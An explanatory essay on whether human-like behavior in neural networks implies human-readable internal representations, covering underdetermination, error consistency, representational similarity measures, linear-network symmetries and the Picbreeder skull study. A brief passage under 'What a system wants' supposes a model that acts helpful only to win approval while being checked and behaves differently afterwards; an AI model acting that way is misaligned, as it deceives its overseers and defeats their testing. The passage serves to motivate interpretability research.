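# Whether human-like behavior at scale implies human-readable internal representations

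## What human-like and readable mean, and how each is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical settings, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Developers have greatly increased the scale of these systems, meaning the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. On many tasks, the choices, errors and judgments of the larger models have come to resemble people's. This resemblance may or may not mean that the models also represent the world as people do, and that people could therefore look inside them and recognize their own concepts. That question belongs to psychology and neuroscience as much as to AI research. It also combines separate claims, since "human-like" can describe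 what a system does or how it does it, and neither is the same as being easy to understand.

### What is inside a network

A network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe units that do little more than add up the activity that reaches them and change their own state according to the sum. Each signal is multiplied by the weight of its connection, so signals of 0.5 and 1 arriving over connections with weights 2 and −0.4 add up to 0.6. The unit converts this sum into its own activity and passes it on. In the networks of the textbook chapter *Questioning Foundations*, this activity lies between 0 and 1.

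Most networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer holds the stimulus, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The output layer holds the response, for instance one unit for each object name that the network can give. Between them lie hidden layers, each of which takes its signals from the layer before. Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, write the whole arrangement as one formula:

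f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W_1 x))

Here x is the input, each W is a table of weights, L is the number of tables, and σ is a simple function that acts on each unit's sum. The calculation runs from right to left. The network multiplies the input by the first table, applies σ, multiplies the result by the next table, and so on.

Suppose the first hidden layer has 1,000 units. Each photograph then produces a list of 1,000 numbers, the layer's activations, which is the network's internal representation of the photograph at that layer. The list can be pictured as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where photographs that produce similar activity lie close together. A feature is a property of the input, such as redness or the presence of a face, that the network represents by the activity of one unit or by a direction in this space.

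Anyone who has the network can print all of these numbers and still not understand them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that researchers know every parameter of the networks they use for image recognition but still struggle to explain what those networks do. They compare this to the nematode *C. elegans*. Biologists know almost all of the worm's nervous system but do not fully understand how it produces the worm's behavior.

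### Three claims that come apart

Calling a model "human-like" may mean that it has behavioral similarity to people, making the same choices, errors or judgments on the same items. Representational similarity is agreement in how two systems arrange the same items internally, regardless of their outputs. A representation is readable, or legible, if a person can describe its parts in words and use that description to predict what the system will do.

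None of these entails any of the others. A chess program may search millions of positions and choose the same move as a grandmaster who considered a handful, so similar behavior can come from different processing. Similar processing can also produce different behavior. If someone copies a network that names animals and swaps the connections to the output units for "cat" and "dog", the copy has the same hidden layers as the original but calls every cat a dog. One person's brain works much like another's and produces similar behavior, yet neuroscientists can read rather little of either brain.

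A system can also be readable without being human-like. A program can play noughts and crosses by numbering the nine squares as in a magic square and looking for three numbers that add up to 15. This method can be described in one sentence, but hardly anyone plays that way. A thermostat is even more readable, and its behavior does not resemble a person's.

### Why outputs do not settle the process

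The gap between behavior and internal process has a long history in the philosophy of psychology. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, states the difficulty in its general form. If one procedure turns certain inputs into certain outputs, then indefinitely many procedures do. All of them yield the same behavior, so the behavior gives no ground for preferring one of them. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who imagined a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The computer may be calculating

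(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

or it may be doing the same with 2n − n in place of the final n. The two procedures agree on every number that anyone could enter, but a machine running the longer one passes through different states on the way. Procedures with the same outputs are weakly equivalent. Strong equivalence demands more: the intermediate states must also correspond one to one, and must follow each other in corresponding order.

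Ordinary programs can also produce the same output through different steps. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Mergesort and Quicksort, two standard methods that produce the same sorted list. Mergesort sorts two halves of the list and merges them, while Quicksort picks one item and divides the rest into smaller and larger ones.

The field usually borrows its terms for this from David Marr, who studied vision in the 1970s and distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level describes what function the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps, and it is not in dispute here because nobody expects a computer chip to look like brain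 tissue. Behavioral similarity is evidence about the computational level, at least for the inputs tested. The claim that a model represents things as people do is about the algorithmic level, and outputs alone are not enough to establish it.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argues in *What is Cognitive Science?* that explaining how a mind works takes much more than predicting which output follows which input. The explanation must specify at least the form in which the mind encodes its representations and the algorithm that computes the output from them. Computers do arithmetic using binary operations that schools do not teach, so a program could match all of a pupil's answers without explaining how the pupil calculates.

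The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme version of the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who write down every such conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and a simple machine that stores the list. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the questioner answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the hour. Its replies will be sensible whatever anyone types, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

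Block also imagines Martians who behave just as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. So he does not hold that intelligence requires human processing. He considers the machine unintelligent because of the particular kind of processing it does. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its inner process. However we define "intelligence", a system can converse about the weather while containing only a list of sentences and nothing that stands for weather.

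A more practical objection is that nobody could build such a lookup table, because it would be far too long for any physical memory. A trained network also has far fewer parameters than there are inputs it can handle, so it cannot be a lookup table throughout, and some more compact procedure must account for its success on inputs that were not in its training data. This seems right, and it rules out the table as a serious hypothesis about real models. It does not show whether the compact procedure is the one that people use.

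### What narrows the candidates

Underdetermination is most severe when the only evidence is correct answers on familiar items. Researchers can usually get more evidence than that.

Observers can try new inputs. Anyone who saw only the first five outputs of Flanagan's computer would conclude that it repeats whatever number it receives, and the sixth output refutes this. The method has a limit, since no input will ever separate + n from + (2n − n). Pylyshyn makes a related point with an imaginary box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse regularly comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order reverses. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". An observer could write a program that reproduces the regularity and still learn almost nothing about the box. If the box were given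 German words instead, the pattern would disappear. Similarly, a regularity in the behavior of a model trained on human data may come from the data and reveal little about how the model processes it.

Response times can also distinguish procedures that give the same answers. In a 1966 study by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, people memorized a short list of digits and then judged whether another digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer, which suggests that they checked its items one by one. They also apparently searched the whole list even after finding the digit. If they had stopped at a match, they would have answered faster for digits early in the list, and each extra item would have added about twice as much time when the digit was absent as when it was present, but neither happened. Buller concludes from this result that, because the brain does not always use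 the most efficient procedure, we cannot assume that the simplest algorithm that fits the behavior is the real one.

Pylyshyn thinks such evidence is enough to study a mind without examining the brain, although he grants that each measurement rests on an assumption that needs independent support. Here the assumption is that more steps take more time. But Buller argues that response times can decide between algorithms only if each kind of computational state corresponds to a kind of brain state, so researchers have to study the mind's procedures and the brain together. A further obstacle with artificial networks is that a network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of steps on every input, so its running time does not provide the kind of information Sternberg used.

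Errors are therefore the most useful behavioral evidence. Any two competent systems will share the correct answers, because the task fixes them, but there are many different ways to go wrong. Systems that make errors on the same items are more likely to have something in common than systems that only reach the same score. Even so, a good match is somewhat suspect when the model has many adjustable settings. Pylyshyn's 1980 article *Computation and cognition* calls this the "degrees of freedom" problem: a theorist can adjust a flexible model after the fact to fit almost any set of observations, unless there is independent evidence for its parts.

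### Error consistency

Error consistency puts a number on how far two systems fail on the same items. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it for comparing people with networks, and built it on Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters. For each item one notes only whether each system was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of items on which both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement will arise by chance, and if the two systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, then

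expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each classify the same 100 images and each get 80 right, as follows.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Network wrong** | 10 | 10 |

The observed agreement is 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. It would be 1 if the two erred on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlapped only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlapped less.

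Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a model in which the network copies the person's result on some share of the trials and otherwise answers independently. When both have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share of copied results, in this case 37.5 percent. When their accuracies differ, kappa also reflects the difference, which limits how high it can be. If the person gets 95 of 100 images right and the network 60, then even if the network fails on every image the person gets wrong, the observed agreement is 0.65 against an expected 0.59, and kappa cannot exceed about 0.15. Kappa is zero if only one of them is perfect and undefined if both are, because the formula then divides by zero.

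The measure is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 percent confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, so the figure of 0.375 from 100 images is rough. They recommend at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75 percent. When they reanalyzed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with human observers, they confirmed that people agree with each other more than the networks agree with people. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, and every network's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbors'.

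A shared tendency to favor certain answers can also inflate kappa. The 2020 study found that networks agreed with one another more than people did. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, traced much of this agreement to how the earlier analysis turned the networks' outputs into answers, which made different networks favor the same categories. Two observers who both say "dog" too often will both get dogs right and many other images wrong, even if they see the images very differently.

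Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy, so on their account a kappa of zero rules out a common strategy. That inference holds only if the errors come from the strategy, since two people who think identically but slip at random moments would also score zero. A high kappa may only mean that some images are so blurred that everyone gets them wrong. Error consistency also records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts as agreement when a person mistakes a cat for a dog and the network mistakes it for a truck.

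### Comparing internal representations

Measures of representational similarity compare two systems using their activations rather than their answers. This is difficult because the systems have different parts. A network's layer may have 1,000 units and a brain recording 100 neurons, and nothing determines which unit should correspond to which neuron.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by comparing distances. Show both systems the same items. Within each system, take the activations for every pair of items and calculate how far they differ, usually as one minus their correlation. This gives a table of distances for each system:

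D(i, j) = 1 − correlation(activations for item i, activations for item j)

The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Suppose that in one system the distance is 0.2 between dog and wolf, 0.8 between wolf and truck, and 0.9 between dog and truck, while in the other the distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The order is the same, so the score is 1, even if the systems have different numbers of units. A high score is evidence that two systems group the items similarly, but it does not identify which features produce the grouping. Grant and colleagues also show that networks that compute the same function can appear similar or dissimilar.

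Linear predictivity asks instead whether one system's activity can serve to predict the other's. Let X be the table of a model's activations, with one row for each item, and Y the corresponding table for a brain area. On some of the items the researcher looks for the table of coefficients B that makes

‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses, and it keeps the fit from chasing noise. The researcher then predicts the responses to the remaining items and correlates the predictions with the actual recordings. Since recordings vary from one showing of an image to the next, studies of the brain commonly express the result as a share of what is predictable at all. That share is what neural alignment means.

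A high score shows that a weighted sum of the model's activity can extract the information in the brain area, but not whether the model uses that information. A model can also score high when only a few directions in its activity are helpful, because the fit can ignore the rest. Among the 19 vision models that Bo and colleagues compared, linear predictivity correlated only moderately with similarity of behavior. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, it did not visibly separate trained models from untrained ones, whose weights are still random. Measures that compare the overall geometry of the representations did better on both counts. Bo and colleagues also found that different measures of behavior agree with each other more than different measures of representation do, so the claim that a model represents things as people do is currently less definite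 than the claim that it behaves as they do.

The choice of measure can change how brain-like a network appears. Qian and colleagues compared only the part of a representation that matters for a given decision. For two categories, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in the activity that best separates them, measured each image's position along it, and correlated these positions between systems. The correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys' visual areas and averaged 0.29 between networks and monkeys. The network-monkey correlation was lower for networks that classified images more accurately, whereas some earlier work with other measures had found that more accurate networks were more brain-like. The figures are provisional because they come from only two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each.

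Readability has no comparable standard score. Its definition suggests a test in which someone describes in words what a unit or direction represents, and others check whether the description predicts the system's activity and outputs on new inputs. A stricter version is a causal intervention. If a direction represents "dog" and later layers use it, artificially strengthening it should push the network's answer towards "dog". RSA and linear predictivity involve no intervention, so they can show that two patterns of activity correspond, but not that either system's behavior depends on the pattern.

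### What a system wants

The same problem arises in judging what a trained system wants, meaning which outcomes its internal processing steers towards. The same behavior can come from different desires, just as it can come from different algorithms. Block recounts two examples from the older debate over behaviorism. What a person does about wanting an ice cream depends on what else that person believes and wants, and someone who is not in pain but has an overwhelming wish to seem to be suffering could behave like someone who is. Similarly, a model might give helpful answers because it aims to help people or because it aims to earn approval while people are checking. Models with either aim would look alike in every test that rewards helpfulness but might behave differently afterwards, which is one reason why people who worry about the risks of AI would like to read its internals as well as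 its answers.

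## Linear networks: one function, many possible representations

A network with two tables of weights and no σ between them is enough to prove that identical behavior leaves the internal representation open. Its formula is

f(x) = W₂W₁x

In a linear network, the hidden layer's activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. The network computes only weighted sums of its inputs, so it is too limited for tasks like recognizing photographs. It is useful to study because mathematicians can write down every setting of the weights that produces a given behavior, which they cannot yet do for most networks with a nonlinearity σ.

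### Changing the hidden layer but not the output

Take any invertible matrix G, meaning a table of numbers whose effect another table, G⁻¹, exactly undoes. Replace W₁ by GW₁ and W₂ by W₂G⁻¹. The output is now

W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before, because G⁻¹ and G cancel. The hidden activations, however, have changed from h to Gh.

Suppose a network has two input units, two hidden units and two output units, and W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix I, so each layer copies its input. Setting G = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first hidden unit's activity by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The new second weight matrix multiplies the first hidden unit's signal by 0.1, so the network still copies its input.

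| Input and output | Hidden layer before | Hidden layer after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Before the change, the middle point is 1 away from each of the others. Afterwards, it is still 1 away from the first point but 10 away from the third. Someone who looked inside the two networks would report that one represents (1, 1) as midway between the other inputs and the other represents it as nearly the same as (1, 0). Testing the networks on new inputs cannot distinguish them, because they give the same output for every input.

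Other choices of G affect readability instead. If the rows of G are (1, 1) and (1, −1), one hidden unit carries the sum of the two inputs and the other carries their difference, so neither stands for the first input alone. All distances grow by the same factor, √2, so an RSA based on distance would still find a perfect match. Linear predictivity does not depend on G at all. Because G⁻¹ turns Gh back into h, weighted sums of the units in either hidden layer recover the other layer exactly, at least without noise or a penalty on large coefficients.

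### Which constraints remove the freedom

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of solutions that minimize a two-layer linear network's average squared error on some training data. The set is larger than G alone suggests, because the hidden layer may also carry aspects of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the second table cancels them. They distinguish four classes of solution by what the solutions minimize besides the training error. In the table, X stands for the training inputs and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squares of all entries.

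| Class of solution | What else is minimal | Does the task fix the similarities between items? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | no |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | yes |

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom the first two classes leave, using a linear network that assigns items to their places in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task as well as any linear network can, but with hidden representations that form the outline of an elephant when plotted as points. In a minimum representation-norm solution, by contrast, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden representations. In a minimum weight-norm solution, the similarities reflect a mixture of the hierarchy and the resemblances among the input patterns.

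The worked example shows why small weights have this effect. Its squared weights sum to 4 before the change and about 102 after it. If G multiplies the first unit by g, that unit contributes g² + 1/g² to the sum, which is smallest when g is 1. But rotating the hidden space doesn't change the sum, so even the two strict classes allow any rotation or reflection. The task therefore determines which items are similar, but not what any single unit stands for. In the hierarchy task, the individual activations still looked arbitrary. So a researcher could find the right similarity structure in such a network and still be unable to interpret its individual units.

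Braun and colleagues considered which kinds of noise would favor small norms. Noise in the input passes through the product W₂W₁, which G does not affect, so it does the same damage for every G. But an error in W₂ does more harm when the hidden activity it multiplies is large, and an error in W₁ does more harm when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled weight noise, the expected extra error is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm class. For the three points in the example, this sum rises from 6 to about 203. Requiring accuracy on new data would not favor small norms, since solutions that do as well as possible on a second dataset can still have almost any hidden layer.

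Brains have a reason to be robust in this way because their synapses fluctuate. An artificial network's weights are fixed once training ends, so any similar pressure has to come from training.

### Networks with a σ

Most choices of G stop working once there is a σ between the two tables, because applying G before σ generally gives a different result from applying it after. Some changes to the network still leave its function the same. A very common σ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. One can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, so the factor-of-10 example still works. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add units that respond to anything at all but have outgoing weights of zero.

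Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a grid, resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's output for any training image. This is weaker than the linear result, since the outputs for new images could change. But they also scrambled the similarities between the images' hidden activations using only rescaling, duplication and padding, which preserve every output exactly. When they added noise to the weights, these transformed networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest.

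### What training selects

Real training, however, does not choose G at random. It starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it may end up in the same small region of solutions every time. There is good evidence for this view. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes directly towards the minimum weight-norm class. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, seems to favor economical solutions even without an explicit penalty. The similarities in the digit network followed the task before anyone altered it, and producing the elephants took deliberate optimization. The proof gives no estimate of how often networks that behave alike have different representations in practice.

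The reply gives less support to the claim that models represent things as people do. If a training procedure always arrives at the same representation, networks trained that way will resemble each other. They will resemble people only if human learning arrives there too, and the mathematics of weight decay doesn't guarantee that. The procedure may also matter, as with the evolved image and its trained copy in the next section.

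Training also does not always settle on one representation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies ReLU networks whose inputs have a symmetry, such as directions on a circle. Four hidden units with preferred directions 90 degrees apart can encode any direction. If all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle φ, a suitably adjusted output layer still recovers the input direction perfectly. But the similarity between the hidden responses to two inputs at right angles is sin φ cos φ, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5. When the networks were trained with weight decay, φ kept drifting for as long as training continued.

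More units make this variation smaller. With the same broad tuning, it falls from 0.5 for 4 units to about 0.025 for 16. However, training sometimes aligned 15 units along four directions, and a penalty on total activity left only four active, which brought the variation back. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. The more two networks differed in φ, the less similar they appeared on a measure related to RSA (r = −0.91), although φ had no visible effect on how well they reproduced the images. Most things in ordinary photographs have a usual way up, which makes the photographs less symmetric, so the effect is probably weaker for networks trained on them.

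### Simple features dominate the activity

Training also favors some features over others for reasons largely unrelated to their importance to the output. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave networks 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained them to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on inputs they had not seen.

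Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for more than 50 percent of the variance in the last hidden layer (the spread of its activity across inputs), and the hard feature for only about 5 percent. The stretched network in the worked example has a similar imbalance. Its first hidden unit accounts for 99 percent of the variance, even though both units matter equally to the output.

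The small signal causally affected the network's answers. In the 2024 study, shifting the hidden activity along the direction associated with one feature could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing any answer about the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift.

Methods that look for the largest signals can miss features that a network computes. A common way to simplify activity is to keep only the few directions in which it varies most. With two directions kept, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one, which recovered only when at least four were kept. RSA had a similar bias: a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Some networks trained on the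 same hard features even resembled each other less than they resembled networks that computed only easy ones. If brains have a similar bias, a model could score well on similarity to them while sharing little beyond their simplest features.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. There are also more ways to represent a hard feature, so its signal is spread over more patterns of activity, and counting all of these patterns as well closed the gap. The bias does not always favor the easier feature. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than color, although they learned color more easily, so no fixed correction would work for every model. These are small networks trained on artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues cite work on a photograph classifier in which simpler features also tended to matter more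 to the decisions, so the strength of a signal would be a better guide to its importance there.

The 2025 article describes an extreme case of unreadable computation called homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with data while they remain encrypted. Each intermediate step is correct but meaningless to anyone without the key. The technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and such computational demands may push trained networks towards simpler formats. But it shows that a system can carry out an orderly calculation without containing anything an observer could recognize as its steps.

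### High similarity scores from different features

The opposite failure occurs when systems that rely on different features look alike. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts a 1990s debate in which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised this possibility. One person might place a dog low on size and in the middle on speed, while another might place it low on usefulness and in the middle on furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, even though the two people are representing different features of it.

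In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) took photographs in ten categories and added to each one a single pixel whose position indicated the category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated at above 0.9 with the distances between the same categories inside a normally trained network. A second network, trained on the altered photographs, learned to use only the pixel. It classified almost perfectly with the pixel and close to chance without it. On photographs with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was nearly as high as the score between two normal networks. Other networks, trained with pixel positions that did not follow the normal network's distances, classified just as well but had much lower RSA scores.

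The same method worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues used 3,200 images in eight categories and recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects. They marked each category with a small white patch in its own position, again arranged to suit the target. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' brain responses as well as networks trained on natural images (p = 0.38 for the difference), even though the monkeys had never seen the patches.

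The experimenters had chosen the positions using the same data they were trying to match. A further experiment with human brain data avoided this circularity. Its images fell into six categories, including human faces, animal bodies and natural objects, and the experimenters placed the pixels by common sense, with animate things near each other and faces near faces. These networks also scored about as well as normally trained ones (p = 0.65), and networks with randomly placed pixels scored lower. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, but a network that used only one pixel should not have scored close to a normally trained one.

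Dujmović and colleagues planted these clues and do not claim to have found equivalents in the datasets that other researchers use, but it is easy to see how such clues could arise there. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and differ from airplanes in all three, so a system that uses only texture could arrange the categories much as a person who uses shape does. Telling the system and the person apart requires images in which shape and texture indicate different categories.

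Some philosophers hold that a representation is just a pattern of similarities, which would make a high RSA score agreement by definition. On that view, the pixel network and the normal network represented things alike until someone removed the pixels, even though neither network had changed. The view also doesn't predict that moving one pixel will change the pixel network's answer but not the normal network's.

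Researchers comparing a model with people sometimes supply the matrix themselves, choosing the weights that best turn the model's activations into human judgments. This can bring out information that the model has but weights differently, but it also makes models harder to tell apart. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models this way to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then had each fitted model generate artificial judgments, as variable as people's, and refitted all 20 models to those judgments. The model that had produced the judgments predicted them best less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of judgments to learn from. They traced the mistakes mainly to how the fitted matrix changed the distances between objects. In the worked example, such a fit could undo G,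 and the two hidden layers would then count as equally human-like.

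## An evolved image and its trained copy: same picture, different internals

Braun and colleagues had to adjust their networks deliberately to get an elephant into a hidden layer, but networks with the same output can also differ inside simply because they were developed differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that people bred by choosing among pictures with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. Although neither is a person, the comparison bears on the inference from outputs to internals, which any argument from human-like behavior also has to make.

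### Pictures bred by choice

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, at first mostly abstract blobs, and picked one or more as parents. The program made small random changes to the networks that generated the chosen images and displayed the offspring. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. The site set no target, so someone who noticed an egg starting to look like a teapot could begin selecting for a teapot. People found butterflies, cars, an apple and a skull this way. The networks started very small and grew over the generations, because some of the random changes added units or connections.

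A separate network draws each picture, running once for every pixel. It takes the pixel's x and y coordinates and distance from the center, plus a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's behavior on all its inputs at once. Coloring each pixel by a hidden unit's activity there produces a similar picture for that unit. A language model has far too many possible inputs for its behavior to be displayed this way.

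Units in these networks use various functions for σ, including a sine and a bell-shaped curve,

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

With x = 0 at the middle of the picture, g is about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Anything later units compute from g(x) alone is therefore the same on the left and the right. A network with such a unit represents left-right symmetry once and can reuse it for the eyes, the cheeks and the jaw.

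To make the copy, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to match the skull's color at each of 256 × 256 pixels. The copy looks identical to the original. Since the same layers can represent the evolved solution, a lack of capacity can't explain why gradient descent found a different one.

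### Inside the two skulls

The hidden units of the evolved network show 24 distinct pictures. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some units correspond to the outline of the skull, others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained copy, the units show irregular, finely detailed patchworks with no obvious connection to a skull. The two sides become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers.

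Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, another makes an eye wink, and the result usually remains a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorts the face and breaks its symmetry with no recognizable pattern. The published examples show each network at its best, but the full set is public. The butterfly and the apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple swings the stem without moving the rest, whereas weights in its copy often alter the stem, body and color together.

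These sweeps are causal interventions, so the contrast does not depend only on how tidy the units look. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) also describes the contrast in causal terms, as one between representations that can match on observed outputs but differ under intervention.

The copy might still represent the mouth, but along a direction that doesn't match any single unit. In the linear networks, rotating the hidden layer could make every unit unreadable without changing the output. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along the directions in which its activity varied most and found only slightly more order. This test is weak, because Lampinen and colleagues showed that a feature the network uses may contribute very little to the variance. A better test varied the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and then sweeping a single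 weight. The evolved network's skull still changed coherently, while the copy's still lost its shape. So coherent changes are common around the evolved network and rare around the copy, though a random search could have missed a few in the copy.

### Two terms and a hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues describe the evolved skull as close to a unified factored representation. "Unified" means that the network represents each regularity, such as symmetry, once and reuses it wherever it applies. "Factored" means that it represents independent features separately, so the apple's stem can move without the body changing. In a fractured entangled representation, the network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms and mixes features that should vary independently. Kumar and colleagues compare this to spaghetti code, full of special cases and copied passages.

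Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that training towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce such representations. They suspect that large language models contain many of them, and that this harms generalization, creativity and later learning. They question what they call representational optimism, the assumption that a model's representations improve along with its performance as developers scale it up.

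The experiment itself shows only that, for three pictures, gradient descent produced networks far more disorderly inside than a known alternative with the same output. Standard ReLU networks trained on the same pictures were disorderly too. These results add to the proof about linear networks by showing that ordinary training can produce a disorderly version even when no one intends it.

### Does the skull stand for larger models?

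There are good reasons to hesitate before applying this result to language models. The copy was trained on every pixel and never had to draw anything else, so it lost nothing by handling the two halves of the face separately. A language model has to respond to text it has never seen, so a mechanism that covers many cases is useful. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetric, but they reply that data will always be sparse at the frontier of knowledge, where they most want models to be creative.

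Another solution might be grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later, sometimes abruptly, begins to solve new ones. Kenneth Stanley, one of the four researchers, responds in the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316* that making a mess and then cleaning it up takes a lot of resources, and may become unmanageable for a model of all human knowledge.

The evolved network's history is a more serious problem for the comparison. Picbreeder's visitors chose among pictures that the program had made by randomly changing weights. If most changes ruined a picture, few of its descendants were worth choosing. The site therefore favored networks whose pictures stay coherent when a weight changes, which is almost exactly what the sweeps measure. Training the copy by gradient descent involved no such selection. The skull's ancestors also became symmetric well before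 they looked like a face, so the skull inherited its symmetry, while the copy was trained directly on the finished picture.

This leaves open whether the disorder comes from gradient descent, the fixed target, the fixed network size or the absence of people. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley that used the same kind of evolution with a Picbreeder image as an explicit target. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports a new version of Picbreeder in which AI models make the choices, but its goal was to reproduce the original's conditions, not the quality of its representations.

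Kumar and colleagues extend their argument to language models mostly on the basis of odd patterns of error. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong in all three. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a list but failed at the same task with words. The researchers infer that the models had separate mechanisms for what should be a single skill. But a single adding mechanism would also fail if an earlier stage gave it the wrong number of geese. The skull experiment makes it doubtful that internals can be inferred from outputs in this way.

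GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that broader training could have fixed the mistake without unifying the model's internal representations. That is a fair reply, but it means that neither failures nor successes can settle the question, so researchers have to examine the internals directly. In one such study they cite, researchers trained a model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and its internal activity came to encode the state of the board. A later analysis found that the model updated the board using many narrow rules, each for particular squares, where a person would apply a few general ones.

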